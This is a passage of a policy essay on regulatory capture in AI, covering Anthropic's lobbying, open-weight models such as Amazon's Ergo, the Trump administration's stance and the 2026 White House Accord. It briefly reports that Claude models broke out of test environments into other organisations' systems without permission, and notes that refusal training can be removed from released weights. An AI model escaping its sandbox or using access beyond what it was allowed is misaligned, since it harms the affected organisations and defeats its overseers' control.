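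Anthropic fits neither version well. It supported SB 1047 when its competitors did not, and it has asked for tests and speed limits that would bind it, so the charge that it wants only light rules is wrong. But it also helped to soften SB 1047, and the confidential draft it circulated in 2026 would have required less of it than its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed in his essay. Amodei maintains that Anthropic has always advocated in private what it published, but the provision that let evaluators certify themselves is hard to reconcile with that claim. The rewritten text that Cimino promised will be a better test than another essay, particularly if it lets the government suspend a model before a court rules.

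## Whether open-weight models weaken the largest companies

A law restrains AI companies only while officials enforce it, but publishing a model's weights has a more lasting effect because nobody can recall the copies. Progressives disagree about whether this weakens the largest companies. Some think downloadable models make researchers, small firms and public bodies independent. Others think those users will still depend on whoever owns the chips, data centres and routes to customers.

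### Khan's case for open weights

Lina Khan argued for open weights in July 2024, when she still chaired the FTC, in a speech to founders at Y Combinator, the startup incubator that campaigned against California's SB 1047. *Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan* (2024) begins by saying that the engineers, computing power and data needed to build a model are so expensive that whoever controls them can shut smaller companies out. A startup that downloads a model avoids most of this cost and can spend its money on a product. It also has less to fear from its supplier. Anthropic could cut off Windsurf because the startup reached Claude through Anthropic's service, whereas a downloaded model would have kept working.

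Two weeks earlier, FTC staff had published a post on the same subject. According to WIRED's *The FTC Is Disappearing Blog Posts About AI*, they preferred the term "open-weight" because people were using "open source" for models with very different characteristics. The staff expected open-weight models to encourage innovation and competition, widen choice and lower costs. The Trump administration later removed the post.

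Public-interest technology groups took a similar view. The Open Technology Institute's *NTIA’s Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models’ Importance to America’s Economy* (2024) lists competition and research among the benefits of open models. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, organised a joint statement in October 2023 against the idea that only tight proprietary control could make AI safe.

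Khan added three warnings to her argument. A company may use openness to attract developers and then close its product once they depend on it, as the FTC accused Facebook of doing to the makers of outside apps. It may also publish weights under a licence that stops others from competing. Criminals can also use open models, for example to clone voices for fraud.

The first danger is milder for users of open-weight models than it was for Facebook apps. An app could stop working the day Facebook withdrew access. Users of open weights keep the last version if the developer stops publishing models, though they gradually fall behind. Mistral, a French company that started in 2023 as an open-source laboratory, kept its Mistral Large model closed in early 2024, as Chatham House notes. In October 2026 it published the weights of Mistral Large 4. Users benefited, but they had no more say in that decision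 than in the earlier one.

### What a published model leaves out

David Gray Widder, who studies open-source software, made the opposing case in *Nature* in November 2024 with Meredith Whittaker of the Signal Foundation and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute. Their paper, *Why ‘open’ AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, grants that outsiders can examine, reuse and build on the most open models, but concludes that openness alone does not disturb the concentration of power in AI. A 2023 version, *Open (For Business)*, described "open" as often "more aspiration or marketing than technical descriptor".

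They reach this conclusion by examining the parts of an AI system separately. The weights are the part developers most often publish. Anyone who has them can run the model or train it further on new examples, which is called fine-tuning. But the weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read the way a programmer reads source code. Licences can also limit how people use them. Meta's licence for Llama 2 required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta's permission.

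Developers publish their training data much less often than model weights. Without the data, outsiders cannot rebuild the model, and they struggle to tell whether it solved a test question or was trained on the answer.

Code is more widely available, but free code can still help a large company. Most developers build models with free toolkits, chiefly PyTorch, created by Meta, and TensorFlow, created by Google. When outsiders improve something written in PyTorch, Meta can easily put the improvement into its own products. It can also hire engineers who already know its tools.

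Labour is the easiest part to overlook. People label the training data and rate the model's answers, often for low pay. Publishing the weights does not raise their wages or reveal who they were.

Computing power is the largest obstacle. Training a leading model takes far more chips than most organisations can buy, and so does serving one to millions of people. In a July 2024 report, the NTIA, the federal agency that advises the president on telecommunications, similarly concluded that open weights were unlikely to change the frontier industry much. Meta expected to have 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of that year, while leading universities had hundreds.

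This analysis explains who can build a frontier model better than it explains who can use one. A hospital that wants software to summarise patients' notes does not need the training data or 350,000 chips. Khan was mostly talking about businesses like that, which build on someone else's model, so much of her case holds even if Widder and colleagues are right. Their paper also describes the industry's structure but does not measure how prices or market shares change after a release.

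*When Openness Fails* (2025) distinguishes the properties of a release, such as its licence, from the actions it makes possible and the effects people hope for, such as autonomy. A model can have an ideal licence and still be impossible to modify if chips cost too much or export controls keep them out of the country. This distinction helps to locate the disagreement between Khan, who expects publication to lead to independence in many cases, and Widder and colleagues, who think it usually does not. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of an online forum for people who run open models at home, found that they disagree too. Purists insist on holding to the term "open source", with some demanding the training data and code as well as the weights, while pragmatists care mainly about how much freedom a release gives them.

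### Open models at the end of 2026

Chinese developers make the strongest open-weight models. Amazon released its own open-weight model, Ergo, on 1 December 2026. Amazon's chief AI and technology officer, Matt Wood, said there had not really been a competitive American one until then. The table shows the scores Amazon (2026) published for Ergo and its rivals, as the percentage of tasks each model solved on its first attempt. It includes Anthropic's Fable 5.2, a closed model, for comparison.

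| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | GLM 5.3 (China) | Ergo (US) | Mistral Large 4 (France) | Fable 5.2 (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, public coding test | 77.9 | 69.5 | 74.2 | 59.1 | 75.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, public coding test | 63.3 | 36.9 | 46.2 | 30.1 | 65.2 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1, public science test | 35.7 | 5.7 | 21.3 | 3.1 | 70.2 |
| Amazon's private software test | 58.6 | 44.3 | 65.4 | 39.4 | 78.7 |
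| Amazon's private test of very long tasks | 13.1 | 9.7 | 20.5 | 7.5 | 72.6 |

Kimi, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, had the best open-weight score on eight of the nine public benchmarks that Amazon reported. Amazon's own model, Ergo, won all three of the company's private tests. Keeping those tasks secret stops developers from training on them, but they may suit Ergo because Amazon drew them from its own businesses. *Amazon's Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house* (Gupta, 2026) reports that Kimi is well ahead of Ergo, 47 to 38, on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

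The best open models match the best closed ones on some ordinary coding work but are far behind on very long tasks and scientific work. Businesses appear to use open models accordingly. Gupta cites a survey by the research firm Futurum in which 42 percent of businesses ran open-weight models in production, mostly for routine or sensitive work.

### A university downloads Ergo

If a university downloads the AI model Ergo for its researchers, it can easily store the smallest official file, which is 626 gigabytes. Running the model is harder because the chips must hold all of it in memory. Guides to running it start with a server with eight Nvidia H200 or B200 chips, and such a server sells for $400,000 to $500,000.

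| What the university needs | Whether it has control | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Yes, within the licence and Amazon's acceptable use policy | Amazon, once |
| Its prompts, its research data and its fine-tuned version | Yes, if it runs the model on its own server | The university |
| The original training data and methods | No, because open weights do not include them | Amazon |
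| Computing power | Only if it buys the server | Nvidia for the chips, or a cloud company for rented time |
| A better model next year | No | Amazon or another developer |

With an open-weight model, the university can study exactly the same version for years and repeat its experiments, while a company selling access to a closed model may change or retire it. The university is also less exposed to the pressure on scholars that Whittaker described in 2021, because Amazon cannot take the model file back if it dislikes a paper, though the licence still applies.

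But renting would be cheaper for most universities. A $450,000 server that lasts four years costs $112,500 a year before electricity and staff. Amazon's cloud charges $1 per million tokens (fragments of words) that go into Ergo and $3 per million that come out. A university that uses 4 billion tokens a year, four fifths of them input, would pay Amazon $5,600. The server would pay for itself only if the university used 20 times as many tokens, around the clock. Gupta reports that in a technical site's test, running Ergo privately cost about twice Amazon's price.

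The university could also choose a much smaller open model that fits on one workstation. That would give it the independence Khan describes at a price it could afford, but the model would be weaker.

### Amazon's release and the two arguments

Khan's side can point out that within the first two days, by 3 December, nine companies were selling access to Ergo, and the cheapest charged 10 percent less than Amazon, according to the price tracker *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* (2026). The university that rents Ergo from Amazon can therefore switch suppliers and keep the same model, which would be impossible if only one company sold it.

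Ergo also puts pressure on the leading closed developers. The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports Amazon's claim that Ergo completes tasks at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Opus 5.5. Amazon says Ergo costs $1.41 per task and succeeds 65.4 percent of the time, against 85.3 percent for Opus. That works out at about $2.16 for each task Ergo solves and $16.50 for each one Opus solves. The saving shrinks if people have to find and repair the failures.

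The other side can argue that Amazon gains from giving away a model that was expensive to make. Fried's *Amazon is entering the AI price wars* (2026) explains that Amazon, unlike a company that only makes models, can publish Ergo and still make money running it. Every business that moves from a closed model to Ergo on Amazon's cloud pays Amazon for the computing. Amazon offers Ergo's faster mode, which produces up to 2,200 tokens per second, only on its own new chips. Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that it was unclear how easily other companies could run the model at first.

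The licence also favours Amazon. A company that wants to sell access to Ergo needs a separate agreement with Amazon if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million in any 12 months. Small hosts can compete freely, but one that grew large enough to threaten Amazon's cloud would need Amazon's consent, which is close to Khan's second warning.

Whether Ergo weakens the largest companies therefore depends on which companies one means. It probably hurts OpenAI and Anthropic, although Amazon is also a major investor in Anthropic. It may hurt Mistral more, since a smaller developer has less other income when a much larger company offers a better model for free. It probably helps Amazon. This mostly fits the pattern Widder and colleagues describe, in which power moves toward the owners of computing infrastructure. The best test will be how much of Ergo's use runs on Amazon's cloud a year from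 now. If most customers run it elsewhere, Khan's side will have the stronger argument.

Kimi is a better example for Khan's side, because no American cloud company made it. An American startup can run it without sending data to China. But Moonshot's investors include Alibaba, which owns one of China's largest clouds, and anyone running Kimi still needs many chips. The Rundown AI mentions reports of possible American restrictions on Chinese AI companies. If the restrictions covered Chinese models, American users would lose the strongest open models and Amazon would lose its main open-weight competitor.

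Ergo also poses a problem for antimonopoly thinkers. Narechania and Sitaraman would bar cloud companies from owning models that compete with their customers'. Under that rule, Amazon could not have released Ergo, and the university would have had to choose a Chinese model, a weaker Western one or a closed one. They could answer that a company without a cloud business would find it easier to build an American open model if it didn't have to compete with Amazon's free one. That is plausible, but such a company would need another way to pay for training.

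### The venture camp's reasons

Venture investors and Khan both support open weights because startups need cheap models, and she praised Y Combinator's president, Garry Tan, as a "fierce advocate for little tech companies". They disagree about mergers, though. Khan told the founders that openness was only one way to help them, and that the FTC was also blocking mergers, examining cloud partnerships and banning clauses that stop employees from joining competitors. The Little Tech Agenda objects to merger enforcement because startups often hope to be bought.

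Free-market groups mostly want government to leave open models alone. The Abundance Institute (2024) told the NTIA to start from the position that the benefits of openness in software outweigh any drawbacks. It noted that a study of 1,607 commercial code bases found open-source code in 96 percent of them. This shows how useful open software is, but Widder and colleagues object to comparing open models with it. Retraining a trillion-parameter model takes a data centre, while a volunteer can rewrite a program on a laptop.

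If Ergo cuts a startup's costs by 90 percent, the founder may not care that Amazon profits too, because that doesn't affect her business this year. It could matter later if Amazon builds a competing product while her startup still runs on Amazon's cloud.

### The misuse objection

Developers can train a model to refuse requests for help with a cyberattack, but someone who has the weights can train the refusals away. Developers also cannot watch how people use copies of the model. Khan said that criminals were already using AI to clone voices and to make sexual images of people, including children, without their consent.

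In 2024 the NTIA replied that the government should monitor the risks without banning any release yet. It proposed that officials collect evidence, compare open models with closed ones, and act if the danger grew. It argued that a ban would also stop researchers and regulators from learning about the technology. TechFreedom (2024), a free-market technology group, argued that the FTC's existing powers over unfair and deceptive practices were better than SB 1047, which it said would create a state agency to license open-weight models. This overstated the threat, because the bill required safety plans and audits but no licence. In *TechFreedom Delivers Remarks at FTC’s August Open Commission Meeting*, the group's lawyer Andy Jung endorsed the FTC staff's list of the benefits of open models while granting that they carry risks.

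Defenders of open models also say that the risk from these models should be compared with what a criminal could already do using a closed model or a search engine. This argument was strong in 2024 because open models were well behind closed ones, but it is weaker now. On Amazon's private software test, Ergo beat the previous generation of closed models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. If a laboratory finds that its newest closed model can help someone make a biological weapon, an open model may be able to do the same within months.

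Monitoring works well for products that a government can take off the market, but an open-weight model cannot be recalled once it is released, whatever the monitoring later finds. Testing the most capable models before publication would address this problem better, and smaller models could be exempt. But an American testing rule would not stop a Chinese developer from publishing first. The rule could then deprive American users of an open model without keeping a similar one from criminals.

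Widder and colleagues distrust both sides of this argument, writing that powerful actors are using claims about openness to shape policy, whether they call openness good for innovation and democracy or bad for safety. A company that sells cloud computing gains from the first claim, and one that sells a closed model gains from the second. As with the warnings of extinction, the fact that a company gains from a claim doesn't show whether the claim is true.

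### Public computing and public models

Some progressives want governments to supply what open weights leave out. The simplest step is shared computing. One university could not keep its Ergo server busy, but 20 universities with the same needs would together use 80 billion tokens a year, about the point where owning the server costs no more than renting from Amazon. A consortium that took in more than $20 million a year might still need Amazon's agreement to offer Ergo to its members as a service.

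Training new models costs far more. The task force that designed the National AI Research Resource, a plan to give American researchers public computing power, asked in 2023 for $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year. The NTIA points out that Meta expected to spend more than $7 billion on AI chips in 2024. States have begun smaller projects. California's SB 53 set up a group to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute, and New York is paying for a computing centre that its universities share.

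Two Swiss public universities and the country's national supercomputing centre went further in September 2025, when they released Apertus, a language model whose weights, training code and data anyone can inspect. This answers the objections about data and code, and a Swiss hospital can adapt the model without depending on a company's future plans. But the largest version has 70 billion parameters, compared with Ergo's 1.1 trillion, and the supercomputer that trained it runs on Nvidia chips.

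A government could accept that gap and build models for work that companies neglect, such as minority languages or public records. Competing at the frontier would cost it billions of dollars a year, and a legislature could cut the money after any election. Publishing a frontier model's weights would carry the same risk of misuse as a company's release. A public laboratory could keep the weights closed and give outside researchers supervised access, but users would then depend on the government much as they now depend on OpenAI.

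## How the second Trump administration took up the charge

People's trust in a government to supply or supervise AI depends on who runs that government. Since January 2025, several of the officials who make American AI policy have come from venture capital, and they brought the investors' version of the capture charge with them. They have made it mostly against Anthropic. In 2026 they also set up their own controls that Stigler would have distrusted.

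### Vance's question about incumbents

Before entering politics, JD Vance was an investor. Roll Call notes that he co-founded Narya Capital, a Cincinnati firm, with Peter Thiel, and that both men backed Rumble, a video site that competes with YouTube. On 11 July 2024, as a senator from Ohio, he spoke at a Commerce Committee hearing on privacy and AI. He said he worried that chatbots would help predators reach children, but also that such legitimate concerns were justifying rules that would "entrench the tech incumbents that we already have". According to the official record, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-732*, he said that chief executives of large technology companies very often came to Congress to describe terrible dangers and urge quick regulation. He feared that if Congress acted under that pressure, it would benefit the incumbents rather than consumers.

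Vance put this to Morgan Reed, whose trade association represents small and medium-sized app developers. Reed agreed, and called it normal behaviour for a company with "significant compliance resources". But he did not want small companies to be exempted, which is the usual remedy. He told the committee that the privacy bill then before Congress might leave exempt businesses outside its override of state law, so they would have to follow 19 state laws while their large competitors followed one federal law.

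Just before Vance spoke, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute told the committee that companies "should not be getting to grade their own homework" and that public bodies should set the tests. She and Vance both distrusted the companies' advice. Kak concluded that regulators should write the standards without the companies, while Vance concluded that Congress should hesitate to regulate. Axios (2024) reported his scepticism the same day and described him as a leading contender to be Donald Trump's running mate. Trump chose him four days later.

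Vance made the same argument as vice president at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, where he said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. His speech put an investors' suspicion into official language. "When a massive incumbent comes to us asking us for safety regulations", he said, leaders ought to ask whether the rule would benefit their people or the incumbent, according to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He promised a level playing field for "big tech, little tech" and everyone else, using Andreessen Horowitz's term "little tech" for startups, and complained about what European privacy law costs small firms. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* welcomed the speech as a vision of "permissionless innovation", the principle that people should be free to build new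 things without first asking the government.

Vance's question is fair, but a rule can benefit both the public and an incumbent. He also did not suggest asking who benefits when a massive incumbent wants no regulation. He did not mention that OpenAI, Google and Meta had all opposed California's SB 1047 between his two speeches, so the incumbents' most important request had been for the governor to reject a safety law.

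### Sacks's accusation against Anthropic

David Sacks, the founder of the venture firm Craft Ventures and Trump's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency, directed the general suspicion at one company, Anthropic. In October 2025, he replied on X to a post by Anthropic's Jack Clark, writing that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (quoted in Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

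The second claim is hard to believe. The Competitive Enterprise Institute counted roughly 1,000 state bills, but many of them dealt with subjects such as deepfakes that have little to do with frontier models. Anthropic had just backed SB 53, but that law's revenue threshold spares nearly all startups.

Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, had supported a state law only because Congress had not acted, and favoured simple rules with thresholds that protect startups. He compared transparency about AI to the labels on food and medicine. He hoped that modest openness now would prevent reactive, restrictive regulation like that imposed on the nuclear industry.

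A week after the accusation, Dario Amodei published a reply. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, points out that Amodei used Vance's words against Sacks. Amodei said he strongly agreed with the vice president that policy should maximise helpful applications, such as medical breakthroughs, and minimise harmful ones. Sacks denied that he was singling out Anthropic. He noted that the White House had recently approved its Claude app for government use, and said the company had chosen to portray itself as a foe of the administration.

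Hoffman, a partner at the venture firm Greylock, which had invested in Anthropic, called the company "one of the good guys". Elon Musk, who runs a competing developer, endorsed Sacks. Nearly everyone in the quarrel had money in AI, so the side each person took is weak evidence of whether the charge was true.

### Woke companies, effective altruists and China

Andreessen accused the bootleggers of seeking profits, and the administration added that large companies also want to control what people think. Vance warned in Paris of "massive players looking to use the tech to censor or control users' thoughts", and mocked image generators that had depicted George Washington as black. He promised that American AI would be free from ideological bias. In July 2025 Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to buy only language models that met a standard of ideological neutrality. Small developers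 and Google alike must show that they meet this standard if they want federal customers, so the administration was willing to impose compliance costs for a purpose it cared about.

The populist version also includes distrust of the experts who give the warnings. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI and a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, directed this distrust at effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to look for the best ways of doing good and whose donors fund much AI safety work. According to Nolan, he argued that effective altruists and the AI safety lobby had traditionally sided with the left and were angry about losing influence. Krishnan called them an "AI safety industrial complex" and accused them of using California to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country".

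Andreessen acknowledged that some people who warn about AI are sincere, like the Baptists who supported Prohibition. Krishnan's account leaves less room for sincerity because it attributes the warnings to lost status. He was right that a law in the state where most leading developers are based affects the whole country. But the theory of a partisan lobby does not explain why some of Trump's supporters share these fears.

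The third addition is competition with China. Sacks said in October 2025 that China was the only other country with the talent, resources and expertise to "basically beat us in AI". This argument against regulation does not depend on capture, because a testing rule that delays American developers by three months does so whether or not a company lobbied for it. It can also conflict with concern for startups. A government that mainly wants to beat China has a reason to help its largest companies, which are closest to doing so, rather than restrain them because they are entrenched.

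### The split on the populist right

The populist right opposes corporate and expert elites in the name of ordinary citizens, and that outlook can lead to more regulation as easily as to less. GZERO Media's *Vance offers AI contradictions* found this tension in Vance, who had praised Lina Khan's work at the FTC although she supports AI regulation. An analyst named Lieber told GZERO that Vance was fundamentally opposed to centralised power. That opposition could help AI innovation if innovation comes from many small companies, and hurt it if only large incumbents can innovate.

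Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri accepts the premise about capture as firmly as Sacks does. At the May 2023 hearing where Sam Altman proposed a licensing agency, Hawley said that industries usually end up controlling the agencies that are supposed to watch them. He suggested letting people harmed by AI sue the companies instead. A company can cultivate one agency for years but cannot do the same with every judge and jury. However, lawsuits come only after the harm. In September 2025 Hawley also backed a preventive measure, co-sponsoring a bill that would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a federal evaluation programme before releasing them.

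Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, signed a public call in October 2025 to prohibit the development of superintelligence. He and Hawley opposed the administration's attempts to block state AI laws. Bannon has said that technology executives in the administration are out of control and that Sacks is a prime example of their conflicts of interest.

Sacks and Bannon disagree about who counts as the industry. Sacks means the few laboratories that ask for rules, and he places investors in startups on the public's side. Bannon puts those investors in the same wealthy class as the laboratories, so he sees a policy of few rules as what the industry wants, whichever of its companies gains most.

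### Vetting models case by case

Trump repealed President Biden's executive order on AI safety in early 2025. For over a year, his administration mostly left developers alone and tried to stop states from regulating them. It changed course because of powerful new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In early June 2026, after weeks of debate, Trump signed an order that laid out a voluntary process for vetting advanced models.

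The White House acted before that process began. According to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), which summarises reporting by Politico, it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable models, which kept the company from releasing its new product. It then pressed OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. By the end of June, the administration had partly lifted the controls on Anthropic's most advanced model, but it was still blocking Fable 5 and had not explained why.

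These controls amounted to a licensing system that no law had created. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group whose members include leading AI companies, asked for "a formal process" in place of one-off decisions. Other industry representatives were afraid that the White House would impose more controls on them if they pressed for answers. Saif Khan, who had advised the Biden administration, called the system "opaque, almost vibes-based". He blamed a lack of preparation, saying that officials who had dismissed the risks had not hired the experts they needed to judge them.

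Decisions of this kind are easier to capture than written rules. A startup can read a published test to learn what it has to do, and a court can check whether officials treated the startup like its rivals. If officials decide each case privately and give no reasons, the developer with the best contacts in the White House has an advantage that outsiders cannot see. Approved customers also benefit. A bank on the list for GPT-5.6 could have used the model to find flaws in its own software while a competitor waited for access.

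But the immediate effect in June was to hurt incumbents rather than protect them, because the government held back two market leaders and gave the companies behind them time to catch up. Two months later, Sacks attacked Amodei's testing plan as "a DMV for AI", although the administration had already made both companies wait with little explanation.

### From hoax to accord

Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Trump called warnings that AI could wipe out humanity a hoax, while his administration quietly split over whether to rein in the technology. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) and *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (Scribner, 2026) also cover his remarks. If the president were the only guardrail, companies would have to persuade only one person.

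Others in the administration's circle kept making the older charge. Sacks wrote that a framework designed by the labs would be another bid for regulatory capture, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also warned about capture that month. Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* that the president's allies had set out to make Amodei the face of AI "doomerism". Within days Amodei had a private dinner with Trump at the White House, a reversal that Berkowitz (2026) describes in *AI's man of the moment*.

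On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's xAI, which the White House later listed under SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. The companies and the administration agreed on dates for these layers at a meeting on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

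| Layer | Who carries it out | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, and keep it from hacking other systems | The company | Roadmap by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Checks that the controls work | An internal team | Team formed by 31 December |
| Independent assessment of the controls | An outside auditor whom the company hires | Auditor hired by 31 December, with no date for finishing the work |
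| Oversight of the other layers | An independent committee of the company's board | First compliance review by 31 January, as an aim |

The first layer responds to real incidents. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission after reaching the internet from test environments, and Meta and OpenAI have disclosed similar failures. But the accord creates no legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

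Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that a federal task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to advise on handling AI. The task force commissioned a report on cybersecurity risks, biosecurity, and the control of models. These are largely the dangers the president was dismissing a month earlier. The three subjects do not include discrimination or surveillance, which progressive critics put first.

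### Six large companies and the administration's own test

Vance had told leaders to be suspicious when a massive incumbent asks for safety rules. Nvidia, Google and Meta, three of the world's largest companies, signed the accord, and no startup did. By Vance's test, the accord deserves at least as much suspicion as SB 53, which elected legislators passed and which exempts small developers.

The administration can answer that nobody has to follow the accord, so it creates no legal barrier to entry. A startup can ignore it without breaking the law or paying for an audit. That is a good answer as long as the accord stays voluntary. But the six companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and the text leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law. If Congress later made those standards compulsory, newcomers would have to pay for safety systems that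 their larger competitors had designed. Sacks warned against this kind of framework in September.

The progressive version of the charge fits the accord as it stands rather better, because the accord resembles the nominal supervision that Richard Olney recommended to a railroad president. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll days before the accord, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 percent said it would be good to slow AI development. The administration answered these concerns with audits that the companies commission themselves, which is close to what Kak meant by grading one's own homework. Earlier promises of this sort produced uneven results. When researchers scored 16 companies on their voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, OpenAI came first with 83 percent and Apple last with 13 percent, though the scores reflect only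 what each company had made public.

To call the accord corrosive capture, critics would also need evidence that the companies sought it to avoid a law. There is plenty of evidence that they have access. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that people who run or invest in AI companies made some of the biggest personal donations to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump political committee, in 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million. Google, Meta and SpaceX were listed as sponsors when the government launched an AI tool on the day of the signing. At the signing, Trump repeated his support for building data centres quickly, which the companies want.

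None of this shows what the companies asked for on safety. Trump had opposed binding rules before they signed, and Anthropic was lobbying Congress for a law at the time. The companies may have accepted the lightest terms a sympathetic president would offer.

### The counter-charge against officials

Critics of the administration say that the capture has already happened, inside the government. Their main evidence is a New York Times investigation, *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself and His Friends* (2025). The newspaper found from Sacks's financial disclosures that he had 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI that his policies could help. His filings listed 438 of the 708 as software or hardware companies. The Times also reported that he had given technology executives remarkable access to the White House and had worked to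 remove obstacles for AI companies, which could bring giants such as Nvidia up to $200 billion in new sales.

The number of stakes measures how widely Sacks invested but not how much he could gain, because a stake of $10,000 counts the same as one of $10 million. *New report examines how David Sacks might profit from Trump administration role* explains that his public filings do not give the remaining value of his AI and cryptocurrency investments or the dates when he sold the others. He received two White House ethics waivers, which stated that he would sell most of these assets.

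Federal law normally makes it a crime for officials to take part in decisions that affect their own finances, but a waiver lifts that prohibition. Kathleen Clark, a scholar of government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, described Sacks's waivers as "sham ethics waivers" in an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2025). She said they lacked objective analysis and compared them to a presidential pardon in advance. A statement on the progressive site Common Dreams demanded his resignation and said that his status as a special government employee, a part-time post, exempted him from key anti-corruption laws. That overstates the exemption, since he would not have needed waivers if the conflict-of-interest law had not applied to him.

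Sacks denies that he has used his position to benefit himself. Fortune (2025) reports that several Silicon Valley leaders defended him, including Sam Altman. Altman's support is awkward for Sacks, who presents himself as defending startups against the large laboratories, but it may reflect friendship as much as policy.

Like Sacks, Scott Kupor has industry ties. Kupor, a vice chair of the task force that negotiated the accord's deadlines, was a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz before he joined the government. Past employment is weaker evidence than current holdings, and people who know an industry often come from it. Still, Andreessen Horowitz has publicly stated its AI policy goals, and one of its former leaders is among the officials who deal with its competitors.

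Sacks inferred Anthropic's motives from what it stood to gain. The same reasoning would make his own investments evidence against him, and he held public power when he made his decisions, whereas Anthropic could only ask for things. Carpenter and Moss would accept neither inference without evidence about particular decisions. The repeal of Biden's executive order is a poor candidate for capture by Sacks, because the Republican platform had promised it in July 2024, before he held any office. The Times reported that he recommended some AI policies against the advice of national security officials, and those policies are a better candidate. To prove capture in those cases, investigators would need to find out which companies had asked for the policies and what Sacks still owned at the time.

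## The dispute over overriding state AI laws

Federal preemption of state AI laws was one of the policies Sacks pushed hardest in office. Both camps use the capture charge in this dispute but reach opposite conclusions. Startup investors say that fifty sets of AI rules favour companies with large legal departments, so Congress should replace them with a single light standard. Progressives answer that Congress has passed no such standard, and that removing state rules without replacing them would itself be what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture.

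### The moratorium of 2025

In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year ban on state AI regulation to the tax and spending bill that Trump called the One Big Beautiful Bill. The ban would have stopped states from enforcing most laws aimed at AI models or automated decisions, without setting any federal AI rules in their place. General laws, such as those against fraud, would still have applied.

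The Senate was considering the bill under a budget procedure reserved for taxing and spending, so Senator Ted Cruz of Texas made the ban a condition of federal funding. To get a share of $500 million in new funds for AI infrastructure, a state would have had to pause its AI laws. Opponents feared the wording also put at risk the $42 billion Congress had already set aside for broadband.

Sacks and Andreessen Horowitz supported the moratorium. That June, the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to pass it. Dario Amodei opposed it in the New York Times and asked for a federal transparency rule instead.

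The opponents had little in common. Democrats wanted to keep state protections for consumers and civil rights. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, objected to losing their power to protect their residents. According to *The Age of AI Anxiety* (Tran, 2025), Steve Bannon called the moratorium a giveaway to Silicon Valley and helped organise the populist right against it. Senator Marsha Blackburn, whose state of Tennessee protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices, negotiated a five-year version with Cruz and then abandoned it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 for her amendment to strip the moratorium from the bill, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting against.

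Fewer senators opposed preemption than voted to strip the provision. Cruz himself voted to strip it after his compromise collapsed. But a second attempt at preemption that year also failed, and NOTUS attributes both defeats to bipartisan opposition.

### The executive order and what followed

Trump then tried to bypass Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order directed the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. It also denied states with "onerous" AI laws any federal broadband money left over after they had paid for their networks. The table compares the order with the other federal proposals, drawing on Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) and, for the June draft, Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

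| Proposal | Effect on state law | New federal duties for developers | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Pause most AI laws for ten years | None | Stripped by the Senate |
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | Lawsuits against states and loss of leftover broadband money | None | In force |
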